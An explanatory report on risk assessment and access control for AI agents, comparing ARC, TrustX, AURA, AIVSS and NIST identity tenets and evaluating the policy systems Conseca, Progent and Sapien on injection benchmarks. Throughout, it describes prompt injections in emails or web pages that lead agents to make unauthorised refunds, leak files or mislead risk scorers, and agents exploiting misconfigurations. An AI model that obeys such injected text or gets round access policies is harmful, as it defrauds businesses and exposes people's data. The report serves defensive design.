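Under ISO's management standards for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and AI (ISO/IEC 42001), an organisation builds its own list of controls instead of cutting down a baseline from SP 800-53B. It assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, and then checks its list against the standard's annex for anything it has overlooked. It records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, and whether they are in place, along with a justification for each excluded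 annex control.

The Statement is a good defence against silent omissions because an auditor can check it line by line. It is weaker at ensuring that organisations set values such as a review frequency. Open Security Architecture's *AU-06 Audit Monitoring, Analysis, And Reporting* matches AU-6 to several entries in ISO/IEC 27001, including those on logging and monitoring. The logging entry requires organisations to produce, store, protect and analyse logs, but has no blank for a frequency. The document agent's company could mark it "applicable, implemented" without ever deciding to review logs on Mondays. An organisation that uses both AU-6 and ISO/IEC 27001 could write its AU-6 values into the Statement.

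### Where the procedure breaks

NIST does not allow organisations to drop controls arbitrarily, and it expects them to be able to defend each decision. Security plans are rarely public, so it is hard to know how well organisations comply. An entry that says only "not applicable" doesn't explain why a control was left out. A better entry would state the fact the exclusion depends on. For example, the document agent's company might record that it left out checks on outgoing messages "because the agent has no tool that can send anything". If somebody connects the agent to email a year later, anyone reading the entry can see that the exclusion no longer holds.

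An organisation can also fill in the blank with a useless value. Tarleton State University's *AU-6* calls for routine log reviews "at a frequency appropriate for the level of risk". No single interval would suit all of the university's many different systems, but unless someone sets an interval for each one, an auditor can't establish that a review is late.

Copying a definite value has the opposite problem. myctrl.tools, a third-party copy of the controls, gives FedRAMP's frequency for AU-6 as "at least weekly". A weekly review happens to suit the document agent, but with the daily limit assumed above it would expose the shop to losses of €12,000. FedRAMP meant the figure for cloud services sold to federal agencies, and the shop can't learn that from the number alone. FedRAMP's preview of its 2026 requirements no longer gives a fixed frequency and refers providers to separate rules on detecting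 and responding to vulnerabilities. A company that copied "weekly" without a reason could not tell whether that change matters to it.

Overlays could prevent much of this copying, but they take time to write and agents change quickly. The guidance they build on is also incomplete. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST still plans to examine how logging and monitoring should change for AI, and may then update its guide to log management. Participants in the workshop behind that plan warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. A fraudster who automates his emails could use up the refund agent's daily allowance in minutes, and only the payment limit would contain the loss until the next morning's review.

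## Choosing which risks apply to an agent

NIST's procedure lets an organisation add controls for risks that the baseline misses, but the organisation has to find those risks itself. Singapore's ARC Framework gives a central team that oversees many agents a method for finding them. The team keeps one register of things that can go wrong with agents. For each new agent, it picks the entries that apply, scores them, and requires controls only for those that score high enough.

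### From capabilities to a list of risks

The team begins by describing the agent's components, design and capabilities. The components are the model, tools, instructions and memory. The design covers how several agents connect, what each may access and what the system records. The capabilities are the kinds of action the agent can take on its own. Khoo and colleagues list 13 of these, including running code, searching the internet and making business transactions. They prefer capabilities to a list of tools because many search tools do the same thing, while a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can do several different things. They also think people without technical training find it easier to judge the risk of an action than of a tool.

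Each register entry links one of these elements to a way of failing and a harm. An agent can fail on its own, an attacker can manipulate it, or one of its tools or resources can break. The harms range from data breaches to false information. For example, prompt injection through malicious websites is listed under internet access, involves an attacker, and can lead to almost any of the harms.

The draft register lists 46 risks, each supported by a real example or an academic study, according to Khoo and colleagues. Eighteen come from components and design, and roughly correspond to what GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* calls baseline risks, which apply to every agent. The other 28 each apply only to agents with a particular capability.

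The document agent plans its searches, reads files and writes answers. These capabilities add 12 risks to the 18 common ones, so it starts with 30. The refund agent plans, reads the order database, calls other systems and makes payments, which adds nine risks, so it starts with 27. The refund agent is more dangerous but has fewer risks on its list, because six of the document agent's risks concern generated content, such as invented facts or copyrighted text, and the refund agent doesn't write to anyone. The number of applicable risks is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is compared with others.

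The lists also contain risks that can't occur. The register has a single capability for managing files and data, which covers both reading and deleting them. The document agent's list therefore includes the risk of deleting files, although the agent has no write access. The scoring step has to remove such entries.

### Scores and thresholds

The team scores each risk's impact from 1 (minimal) to 5 (catastrophic) and its likelihood from 1 (very rare) to 5 (very likely). Impact depends on the domain, the use, how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is. Khoo and colleagues note that an invented fact might be tolerable in marketing copy but not in a legal text. Likelihood depends on how easily someone can repeat an attack, how much access the attacker needs and how good the organisation's general security is.

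IMDA offers a more detailed set of factors, five for impact and five for likelihood, but no scores, weights or cut-offs. Applied to the two agents, they look like this:

| Factor | Bears on | Document agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Impact | Fair, since employees can check an answer | Low, since an error costs money |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Salaries, draft contracts, redundancy plans | Names, addresses, order histories |
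| Ability to affect external systems | Impact | None | Pays out through the payment system |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads only | Reads and pays |
| Reversibility | Impact | Nobody can undo a disclosure | The shop may not recover the money |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Chooses which files to open | Decides whether a refund is due |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Varies with the question | Moderate, with some disputed cases |
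| Exposure to outside content | Likelihood | Limited to what employees store | Every customer email |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | Higher if a supplier limits the company's view of the agent | The same |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent | One agent |

The ARC Framework's criteria don't include reversibility, which matters a great deal for both agents. A company can use IMDA's factors to justify its ARC scores because the two methods don't conflict.

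The two organisations might score some of the register's risks as follows, with impact before likelihood. The scores are invented and assume that nobody has added special controls yet.

| Risk | Document agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of sensitive data through files or databases | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Prompt injection through files or data | 3, 2 | 4, 5 |
| Unauthorised transactions | Does not apply | 4, 4 |
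| Leaked transaction credentials | Does not apply | 5, 3 |
| Invented facts | 2, 4 | Does not apply |
| Deletion or overwriting of data | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |

Each organisation sets a relevance threshold, the minimum impact and likelihood scores a risk must reach before it requires controls. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, the document agent's company needs controls for exposed data, and the shop needs them for injections and unauthorised payments.

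The shop's list excludes leaked credentials because their likelihood is only 3, yet a thief who had them might be able to pay himself without involving the agent. Lowering the likelihood threshold to 3 would put this risk back on the list, as would a rule that any risk with an impact of 5 needs controls, however unlikely. The ARC Framework has no such rule, but a company can add one.

### Controls and what remains

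Every risk in the register comes with recommended controls at three levels. Level 0 controls are the cardinal ones, which an organisation must adopt. It should adopt or meaningfully adapt Level 1 controls. Level 2 controls are best practice, recommended for high-risk systems.

For business transactions, one Level 1 control allows the agent only to propose a transaction, which separate software then carries out. The shop's payment checks, which it chose in place of separated duties, would satisfy this control. Another Level 1 control requires the user to confirm each transaction. The shop would have to adapt it, because the user is the customer asking for the refund and would readily confirm it. At Level 2, Khoo and colleagues suggest fraud detection for proposed transactions and confirmation through another channel when a transaction looks risky.

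The levels don't always match a deployment's priorities. For example, the advice to give an agent sensitive data only when strictly necessary is only Level 2. A company that considered its document agent low-risk could skip this advice, even though disclosing sensitive data is the worst error that agent could plausibly make.

After choosing controls, the team judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those controls in place. Khoo and colleagues doubt that any list of controls can remove every threat. A filter trained on past injections, for example, may miss a new kind. If the residual risk is unacceptable, the organisation has to do more, but the framework sets no threshold for what is acceptable. With the payment limit and daily reviews assumed earlier, a fraudster could still take €3,000 from the shop before the next review, and the owner has to decide whether the business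 can afford that loss.

### Researcher and Vibe Coder

Khoo and colleagues demonstrate the method on two invented agents. One, called Researcher, takes a question, plans its work, searches the web and writes a report. They count 38 risks that apply to it. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, ten remain, and these lead to 17 controls. Prompt injection through websites scores 4 for impact because the harm can spread beyond the system, and 5 for likelihood because attackers have done it in practice and need no access to the system. The controls for it are a filter that detects injections, cleaning of web content before it reaches the model, and a structured search service in place of scraping pages.

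Vibe Coder builds simple web apps for people who can't program and deploys them to a test environment. It can also run code, manage files and change system settings. Of the 48 risks that apply to it, 25 remain at thresholds of 3 and 3.

Khoo and colleagues give two reasons for the longer list: Vibe Coder has more risks to begin with, and its company chose a stricter threshold. The scores for Researcher, which they print in an appendix, help to separate these effects. The appendix marks nine risks as relevant, not ten. Applying other thresholds to the same scores gives these results:

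| Minimum impact | Minimum likelihood | Researcher's relevant risks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | Any | 0 |

Applying Vibe Coder's thresholds to Researcher does not change which risks apply, because Researcher's only risk with a likelihood of exactly 3, the repetition of personal data, has an impact of only 2. At equal thresholds, the gap between Researcher's nine risks and Vibe Coder's 25 must therefore come from the agents and from how people scored them. Khoo and colleagues do not publish a full set of scores for Vibe Coder, so readers cannot check how many of its 25 risks would still apply at thresholds of 3 and 4. The one risk they explain in detail, the deletion of files or database tables, scores 3 and 4 and would apply under either set of thresholds.

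The published numbers are also inconsistent. Of the ten risks the main text names for Researcher, only three are among the nine in the appendix. Two others fall below the threshold there, three belong to capabilities that Researcher doesn't have, and two have numbers beyond the end of the register. Counting from the register gives 28 applicable risks for Researcher and 37 for Vibe Coder, instead of the reported 38 and 48. The main text probably refers to a different version of the register. The examples still illustrate the method, but a company shouldn't use the totals as a benchmark for its own agents.

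### Tiers, averages and multipliers

Other methods rate the whole agent, a single action or a software flaw instead of working through a register. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate the whole agent. Their framework, called TrustX here because it shares an abbreviation with Singapore's, scores twelve dimensions from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

- autonomy
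- scope of decisions
- how closely actions depend on one another over time
- authority to act
- reach into other systems
- scale of potential harm
- memory
- reversibility
- control over other agents
- sensitivity of data
- harm from accumulated information
- routes by which data can leave

An agent is high-risk if any dimension scores 3, or if it works with full autonomy while the user only observes. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is low-risk if every dimension scores 1. Intermediate levels of autonomy can also raise a borderline case from low to medium.

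Apart from the autonomy rules, the highest score alone decides an agent's tier under Liu and colleagues' rules. They say that the average separates low from medium risk, but it never does, because the average can't reach 1.5 unless some dimension scores at least 2, which already makes the agent medium-risk.

Liu and colleagues are deliberately cautious, arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. Their example of a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is rated high-risk because it may handle regulated data. The drawback is that the tiers do little to distinguish between agents. Of the seven typical agents they score, four are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none is low-risk. Even a tool that only suggests the next lines of code to a programmer is rated medium-risk.

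The refund agent pays out money, so it should score 3 for authority to act ("full transaction execution authority" in the rubric), which puts it in the high tier. The document agent scores 2 for data sensitivity if the company considers its files confidential, but 3 if it considers salary records regulated data. A score of 3 would put both agents in the same tier, with the same class of controls, which can include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators. The tier doesn't determine whether the refund agent needs payment limits or whether the document agent's file access should depend on which employee is asking.

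Liu and colleagues' example of a transaction agent shows how much a risk rating depends on the scorer. They describe agents that make purchases and payments, but give them 1 for authority to act, the score for agents that only read or advise. This puts the example in the medium tier. A score of 3, which fits their definition, would have made it high-risk.

A single action, such as submitting a form, is what Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, rate. A language model can propose the relevant dimensions and score them, with people reviewing uncertain cases. Each dimension gets a score *s* between 0 and 1, which is itself a weighted average over the situations in which the action might take place. It also gets a weight *u* for its importance. The overall score is

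γ = 100 × (u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + uₙsₙ) / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

In their sample settings, the system automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and passes those above 60 to a person. Their only worked example is a web agent about to open an account with a user's personal data. This action scores 58, mainly because of doubts about consent and autonomy, so the agent must confirm the email address and verify the user before submitting the form.

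Unlike TrustX, AURA lets low scores offset high ones. Suppose the shop weights five dimensions equally and scores a refund at 0.9 for financial loss and irreversibility and 0.1 for the other three. The result is 42, so safeguards apply. If the shop adds five more dimensions with the same weight and a score of 0.1, the result falls to 26 and the refund goes through automatically, even though it is just as risky as before.

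AURA does include a warning sign for this, a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread, which reaches 64 out of 100 in the ten-dimension example. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review when the average is low but the spread is high. However, their sample cut-offs use only the average, so a company that copied them would miss the warning. One possible weighting they suggest also gives risks unique to an action only 10% of the total, so such a risk could add at most ten points.

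If the language model that scores risk for the refund agent reads the same email as the agent, an injection in that email might cause it to score the refund as harmless. Satta Chiris and Mishra themselves conclude that language models alone can't provide reliable or accountable risk evaluation in most contexts.

OWASP's system for scoring flaws, AIVSS, reached version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It starts from CVSS, the usual standard for rating the severity of software vulnerabilities, then considers how much an agent could amplify the damage. Assessors score ten characteristics of the agent as 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. These include autonomy, access to tools, memory across sessions, and the ability to take on other users' permissions or change its own code or instructions. The security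 vendor Spektion says the final score combines the CVSS score, the agent score, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing mitigations.

AIVSS is useful once somebody has found a flaw. If both invented agents used the same faulty software to read files, AIVSS could help their owners decide how urgently to fix it. The refund agent would score higher for autonomy and tools because it can pay refunds without a person's approval. But AIVSS doesn't help the shop with a customer who lies about a missing parcel, since no software is faulty.

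### How far to trust the scores

All these scales are ordinal, which means that the numbers rank risks without measuring the distances between them. A risk with an impact of 4 is worse than one with 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, or that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5. AURA's score is a weighted average, so it depends entirely on the steps being equal, and OWASP puts its scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 directly into an equation. The ARC Framework largely avoids the problem by comparing impact and likelihood with separate minimums instead of multiplying them. The drawback is that a one-point difference can remove a risk from the list, as it did with the shop's leaked credentials.

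The usefulness of a threshold also depends on how well the risks are scored. Khoo and colleagues give Vibe Coder's deletion of data a likelihood of 4, although they describe such failures as "relatively rare and not easily reproduced". They give Researcher's unsuitable plans a 2 because these are "generally rare". If the deletion risk had also been given a 2, it would have fallen below Vibe Coder's threshold, and the team would not have had to add controls for it. For Researcher, the appendix also scores the impact of being unable to audit failures as 1 in one place and 2 in another, but neither score reaches the threshold, so the inconsistency does not change the result.

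Two people in different departments would probably disagree more than this. Khoo and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Satta Chiris and Mishra do not report testing whether independent assessors reach the same scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their rubric differently and get different results. A company can run a small test by having two people score the same agent separately and comparing which risks pass the threshold. If one list has four risks and the other has twelve, the company should define each point on its scale before relying on either list.

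A risk can also score low because a control is already in place, and that control may then be left out of the requirements. Researcher's risk from untrustworthy models gets a likelihood of 1, which puts it below the threshold, because the system already uses verified models from trusted providers. But using only trusted models is the register's own Level 0 control for that risk. Untrusted text in the agent's instructions also scores 1 because markers already separate it from the system's own text, and those markers are a Level 0 control too. In the worked example, Khoo and colleagues take controls only from the relevant risks, so neither control would appear among the requirements. A developer could later switch to a cheaper, unknown model without violating any requirement. To prevent this, a company can score risks as if the controls were absent, or apply every Level 0 control regardless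 of the threshold.

The threshold depends on how much risk an organisation is willing to take. Khoo and colleagues accept that some companies will set it higher to keep the number of relevant risks small. This is reasonable if the company sets the threshold before scoring the agent. If the team scores the agent first and then picks a threshold that leaves four risks instead of nine, the threshold reflects how much work the team wants to do rather than how much risk the organisation will accept. Having someone outside the project approve any later exception also makes this harder to do.

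### What the register can miss

Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support. This keeps speculative risks out of the register, but it also excludes new kinds of failure until someone documents them. They describe their evidence as conceptual, with worked examples but no empirical evaluation yet, and leave validating the risks and controls to future work. Nobody has shown that Researcher would be safer with its 17 controls than with 17 others, or that an agent judged to have no relevant risks is safe.

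The register defines an unauthorised transaction as one that exceeds the agent's limits or authority. A €40 refund to a customer who lies about her parcel may be within both, and it involves no injection, so the shop has to add its own entry for refunds it doesn't owe.

Risks that arise from a combination of capabilities are harder to spot. Someone scoring the refund agent one risk at a time might give an injection in an email an impact of 2, because reading an email changes nothing, and unauthorised payments a likelihood of 2, because the agent has clear instructions about when to pay. Both risks then fall below the threshold, and the assessment misses the shop's biggest problem, which is that an email can cause a payment. Khoo and colleagues recognise risks of this kind, but leave them to the judgement of residual risk at the end, after the team has chosen its controls.

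TrustX has a similar weakness because it assigns a system of several agents the highest risk tier of any agent in it. If one medium-risk agent can read confidential files and another can send email, TrustX still rates the pair medium-risk, even though together they can send the files to a stranger, which neither could do alone.

IMDA lists complexity from a combination of factors as something that makes failure more likely. It also recommends threat modelling, which means working out step by step how an attacker could compromise the system. One technique, taint tracing, follows untrusted data through every part of the system it can reach. In the shop, a stranger's email reaches the model, which can call the payment system, so only the payment system's checks can stop the email from triggering a payment. For the document agent, the path ends at an employee's screen. Drawing both paths takes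 perhaps an hour for agents this simple, and would reveal a combination of factors that is easy to miss when each is scored separately.

### Why use a rough method at all

Khoo and colleagues consider threat modelling highly complex, especially for developers without security training. An organisation with two agents can probably do it for both, but one with two hundred needs a way to decide which agents to model. Even a crude shared form would be more consistent than leaving this to each developer's impression. With a common register, developers also know which controls a capability will require before they add it, so they are less likely to have to rebuild later. The central team can see which risks recur across the organisation and check what developers have declared.

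Written scores also let other people check a developer's judgment. An outsider can find the inconsistent uses of "rare" in Khoo and colleagues' examples only because the examples give a reason next to every number. If a developer had simply declared Vibe Coder safe enough, the outsider would have had nothing to check. The reason is therefore more useful than the number, and a form that asks only for numbers loses most of the benefit.

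The scores only need to be good enough to identify that the refund agent needs closer examination and a tool that suggests meeting times does not. The ARC Framework can do that if the company defines its scales, sets the threshold in advance and traces combinations separately. Choosing a payment limit or review frequency requires other evidence, such as how much the shop loses to fraud in a normal month.

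## Setting access to tools, data and systems

Access settings limit the damage an agent can do once an email has fooled the model. A deployer has to fix seven of them:

- which tools the agent has
- whether each tool only reads or can also change something
- which arguments a tool accepts, meaning the values the agent passes to it, such as an order number or an amount
- which classes of data the agent may see
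- which network destinations it can reach
- whose identity it acts under
- how long its credentials last, meaning the keys or passwords that prove this identity

These values would suit the two invented agents:

| Setting | Document agent | Refund agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search the file store, open a file | Read the mailbox, look up an order, pay a refund | Neither task needs anything else |
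| Read or write | Read only | Reads emails and orders, writes only refunds | Employees want answers, customers want money |
| Arguments and amounts | At most 30 files per question | An existing order; no more than the customer paid, less earlier refunds; only to the original card or account; €1,500 a day in total | One agent could copy files in bulk, the other could pay out too much |
| Data classes | What the person asking may open, except salary and redundancy files | Orders, deliveries and earlier claims, but no full card numbers | A wrongly set file permission would expose salaries; the payment system already has the card |
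| Network destinations | File store, model provider | Mail server, order database, payment system, model provider | On the open web, either agent could pick up injections or leak data |
| Identity | Its own account, on behalf of the employee asking | Its own account | Employees have different rights; customers have none in the shop's systems |
| Credentials | Ten minutes | One day | An answer takes seconds; refunds arrive at all hours |

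Excluding the salary tables from the agent's access protects them even if somebody sets a file's permissions wrongly, which will happen sooner or later. The exclusion causes little inconvenience, because the few people in the personnel department who need the tables can open them directly. The limit of 30 files stops an employee from copying a whole folder with a single question, but they could still do it by asking repeatedly.

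The network setting is less convenient. If a customer's email links to a photo of a broken vase, the refund agent can't open it, so the customer has to send the photo as an attachment. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices that NIST and two other US agencies published on 16 October 2026. These include keeping strict lists of permitted destinations and routing all traffic through a monitored gateway. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but deployers can use the practices too. The agencies also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, so telling an agent not to visit other sites doesn't replace blocking those sites on the network.

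### Agent identity and NIST's tenets

The quickest way to set up an agent is often to give it somebody's login. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST has seen people overshare their credentials with their agents. If an employee gives the document agent her password, it can open everything she can, including her payslips, for as long as the password works. The log shows her name whether she or the agent opened a file. NIST says weak practices like this are largely the same problems that identity management has had for decades.

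NIST's principles for agent identity address this. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), posted on 27 October 2026, sets out ten tenets and builds on more than 600 responses to a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, every agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved when the stakes rise, and the agent should leave a record that it can't alter and that reveals tampering.

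The tenets work in combination against threats such as the confused deputy, a program that has more rights than the person asking and lets that person use them. The document agent would be a confused deputy if someone in sales asked about redundancies and it searched the whole file store under its own account. Four measures together prevent this. The agent passes on the user's identity (delegation) and has no wider rights of its own (least privilege). The access rules sit outside the model (policy separation), and ordinary code applies them the same way every time (deterministic access decisions). If the company leaves out delegation, for example, the code can't identify the question as coming from sales.

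Biometric Update reports that how strictly an organisation applies the tenets should depend on how risky the agent's transactions are, where it runs, and which data, tools and skills it has. For the refund agent, the transactions matter most. The shop should be able to revoke the agent's right to make payments without cutting off its access to the mailbox, so that it can still sort emails for the team during an attack. The agent's environment includes a mailbox that strangers can write to, which is another reason to keep the payment rules away from the model. The document agent carries out no transactions, but the data it can access justify the effort of tying each search to an employee.

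Not every organisation can buy a product that does all this. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it plans a practice guide with example implementations. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, also sees a gap between the fine-grained answers agents need from identity systems and what organisations have in place. For example, if a file store can't accept "this agent, for this employee" as an identity, it needs an extra program in front of it to check the employee's rights.

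### Why a role is too wide

Companies usually grant access by role. Someone in finance receives every permission that finance work might need, because issuing new permissions for every task would take too long. An agent with the same permissions holds all of them during every task, including those the task doesn't need, and an attacker who takes over the agent can use any of them.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) examines how much difference this makes. Noyan used 600 invented task descriptions from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions the task needs. He trained a small language model on 500 of them to predict those permissions and tested it on the other 100. He measured an agent's exposure by weighting each permission from 1 to 3 according to its risk and adding up the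 weights, so an agent with all 15 scores 31.

Limiting each agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of this exposure, and adding the task-based predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%. However, the measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The role limits withheld a necessary permission in 2 of the 100 test tasks, and the combination did so in 23. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that at least 90% of the permissions it grants are necessary, averaged over the permission types. No configuration met both conditions.

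At the same thresholds, Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given only six examples, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the trained model. But it granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23%. Which model is better depends on whether stalled tasks or unnecessary permissions would harm the company more.

Noyan also tested fixed bans on risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests, which together allow an agent to leak data. With the predictions switched off, the bans reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks there. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair. A ban that takes effect only when an agent tries to use the second permission should avoid blocking most of these tasks, but Noyan hasn't tested one. None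 of his tests involved a working agent or a real attack.

### Generating a policy for each task

Predicting permissions still leaves their use open. An agent that may pay refunds could pay any amount to anyone. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes writing a new set of rules, a policy, for each task. Their system, Conseca, works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request, the documentation of the tools and some trusted context, and writes a policy with a reason for each rule.
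2. The agent starts work and proposes a tool call.
3. Ordinary code compares the call with the policy and either runs it or returns the reason for refusing it, so that the agent can try something else.

The model that writes the policy never receives incoming emails or web pages, so an injection in them can't change the policy. The injection can still mislead the agent, but the code blocks any call that the policy doesn't allow.

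The developer decides which context to trust. In the prototype, the trusted context includes email addresses and the names of files and folders, but not their contents. Trusting more context makes the rules more precise, but also gives attackers more places to hide instructions. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address can be long enough to contain instructions.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change while the agent works. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions, and the system blocks any call that no rule covers. After a tool returns new information, a language model may propose a new policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when

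A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old one didn't. Every other change is an expansion, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, decides which of the two it is. Narrowings take effect automatically, while expansions need approval. The language model that proposes the change may have read an injection, but it can't gain new permissions without this approval.

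Sapien, which Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, presented in October, also covers the order of calls and what earlier calls returned. Suppose an employee in customer service types "Refund order 48213". In Sapien's notation, with invented tool names, the policy could be:

```
get_order(id="48213")@order .
pay_refund(order_id="48213",
           amount=PREDICATE(still_owed),
           account=PREDICATE(original_account))

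def still_owed(amount):
    paid = order.result["paid"]
    refunded = order.result["refunded"]
    return 0 < amount <= paid - refunded

def original_account(account):
    return account == order.result["paid_from"]
```

The dot after the first call means "then", so the agent must look up the order before paying. Sapien stores the result of the lookup in the variable `order`. The first function accepts an amount only up to what the customer paid, minus earlier refunds, and the second accepts only the card or account the customer used. The policy contains only one payment, so the code will block a second one.

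The other two systems can't easily do this. Conseca writes its policy before the agent starts, so it could include the correct amount only if the developer treats order records as trusted, which would be risky if a record contains a delivery note typed by the customer. Progent's rules apply to single calls, not to the sequence of calls. Progent could first allow a payment of any amount on order 48213 and narrow the policy after the lookup, but until then the agent could overpay. It could instead leave out the payment at first, but adding it later would count as expanding the policy, which somebody would have to approve.

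All three systems assume that the person who sets the task is honest. The employee in the example is, but the refund agent normally gets its tasks from customers' emails. If a language model writes the policy from a fraudster's email, the policy will allow what the fraudster asks for.

The shop can avoid this by writing the policy once, as a template. When an email arrives, ordinary software looks up the orders placed from the sender's address and fills in their numbers, so no model has to read the email to write the rules. A fraudster can forge the address, but the refund still goes to the card that paid. Since the refund agent has only one kind of task, the template can stay the same for months. Tiffany and colleagues also consider fixed rules suitable for single-purpose agents. Their own system is for general assistants, which might summarise an inbox and then pay an invoice.

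The document agent doesn't need a generated policy either, as long as it can only read and has the same access rights as the employee asking. Its worst error also appears in its answer, which neither Progent nor Sapien can block because it isn't a tool call. They could only limit which files the agent opens before it answers.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 office tasks on a Linux computer, such as backing up important files by email, and repeated the set five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that only prohibited deletion, and none with a fixed policy that prohibited all changes. To test security, they planted one email asking for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked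 the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The fixed policy against deletion didn't block the forwarding. Tsai and Bagdasarian present their experiment as a small-scale demonstration.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated offices and banks that CAISI also used, with the 2024 model GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without protection and in 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, but they give no figures for the time Progent adds.

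Both results are for a careless user who approves every expansion. Without any updates, the first policy had already reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. The rate fell to 0% with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer would always refuse to add a malicious address. A tired reviewer might not recognise one. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer wouldn't have many to read.

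The gain is smaller for models that already resist attacks better. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks designed to manipulate Progent's policy updates, which raised the success rate only slightly.

Tiffany and colleagues measured security differently, by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent completely and checking whether the policy would allow any series of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They used all 97 AgentDojo tasks, in 949 combinations of task and attack. They also used 108 longer tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark with more than 600 tools, and created 212 attacks for them. They compared Sapien with an agent that had no policy and with a simple list of permitted tools, which another model call generated for each task. The AgentDojo figures in the table are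 ranges over four models, and the Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| | No policy | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out, AgentDojo | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Attacks ruled out, Toolathlon | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Average time per task, AgentDojo | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Average time per task, Toolathlon | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The AgentDojo results don't show that Progent is safer than Sapien, because the two tests counted attacks differently. Tiffany and colleagues found that Sapien left 5% to 7% of attacks open, whether or not the model would have resisted them, so their figures are closer to a worst case. Shi and colleagues found that 1.0% of attacks succeeded against Progent, but in their test an attack also had to fool the model, which often resisted.

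The tool list did much worse on Toolathlon because the attackers there used tools that the task itself required. The refund agent has the same problem, since a false refund needs only the payment tool, which the agent needs for its own task.

The agent completed only slightly fewer tasks under the stricter policies. With Sapien, the agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks with all four models, it completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy.

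The added time matters more for short tasks. On AgentDojo, writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds, while checking a call with ordinary code took less than a millisecond. A customer who has waited a day for a refund won't notice another minute, but an employee who expects an answer from the document agent in ten seconds will. Noyan's small model should be much faster, since similar models take tens to hundreds of milliseconds in published measurements. However, it only decides which permissions to grant, not how the agent may use them.

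### Errors in the generated policies

A generated policy can be too strict because the model writes it without access to the data. In one AgentDojo task, the policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", which the user had typed, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Another policy rejected a change to a rent payment because the user had called it a standing order and the bank had stored it as a single payment. Sapien blocked 54 calls in the AgentDojo runs, and the agent followed only 17 of them with an allowed call. More than half of the tasks with a blocked call failed. On Toolathlon, where there are usually several ways to do something, the agent recovered from 84% of blocks within one retry.

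Other policies were too loose. One restricted which scheduled payment the agent could change but not who the new recipient could be, so an attacker could have redirected the money. In another, the model misspelled an argument's name, which left the real argument unrestricted. Software can catch the misspelling by comparing the policy with the tool's documentation. The missing restriction on the recipient is harder to catch because the policy is valid and looks complete.

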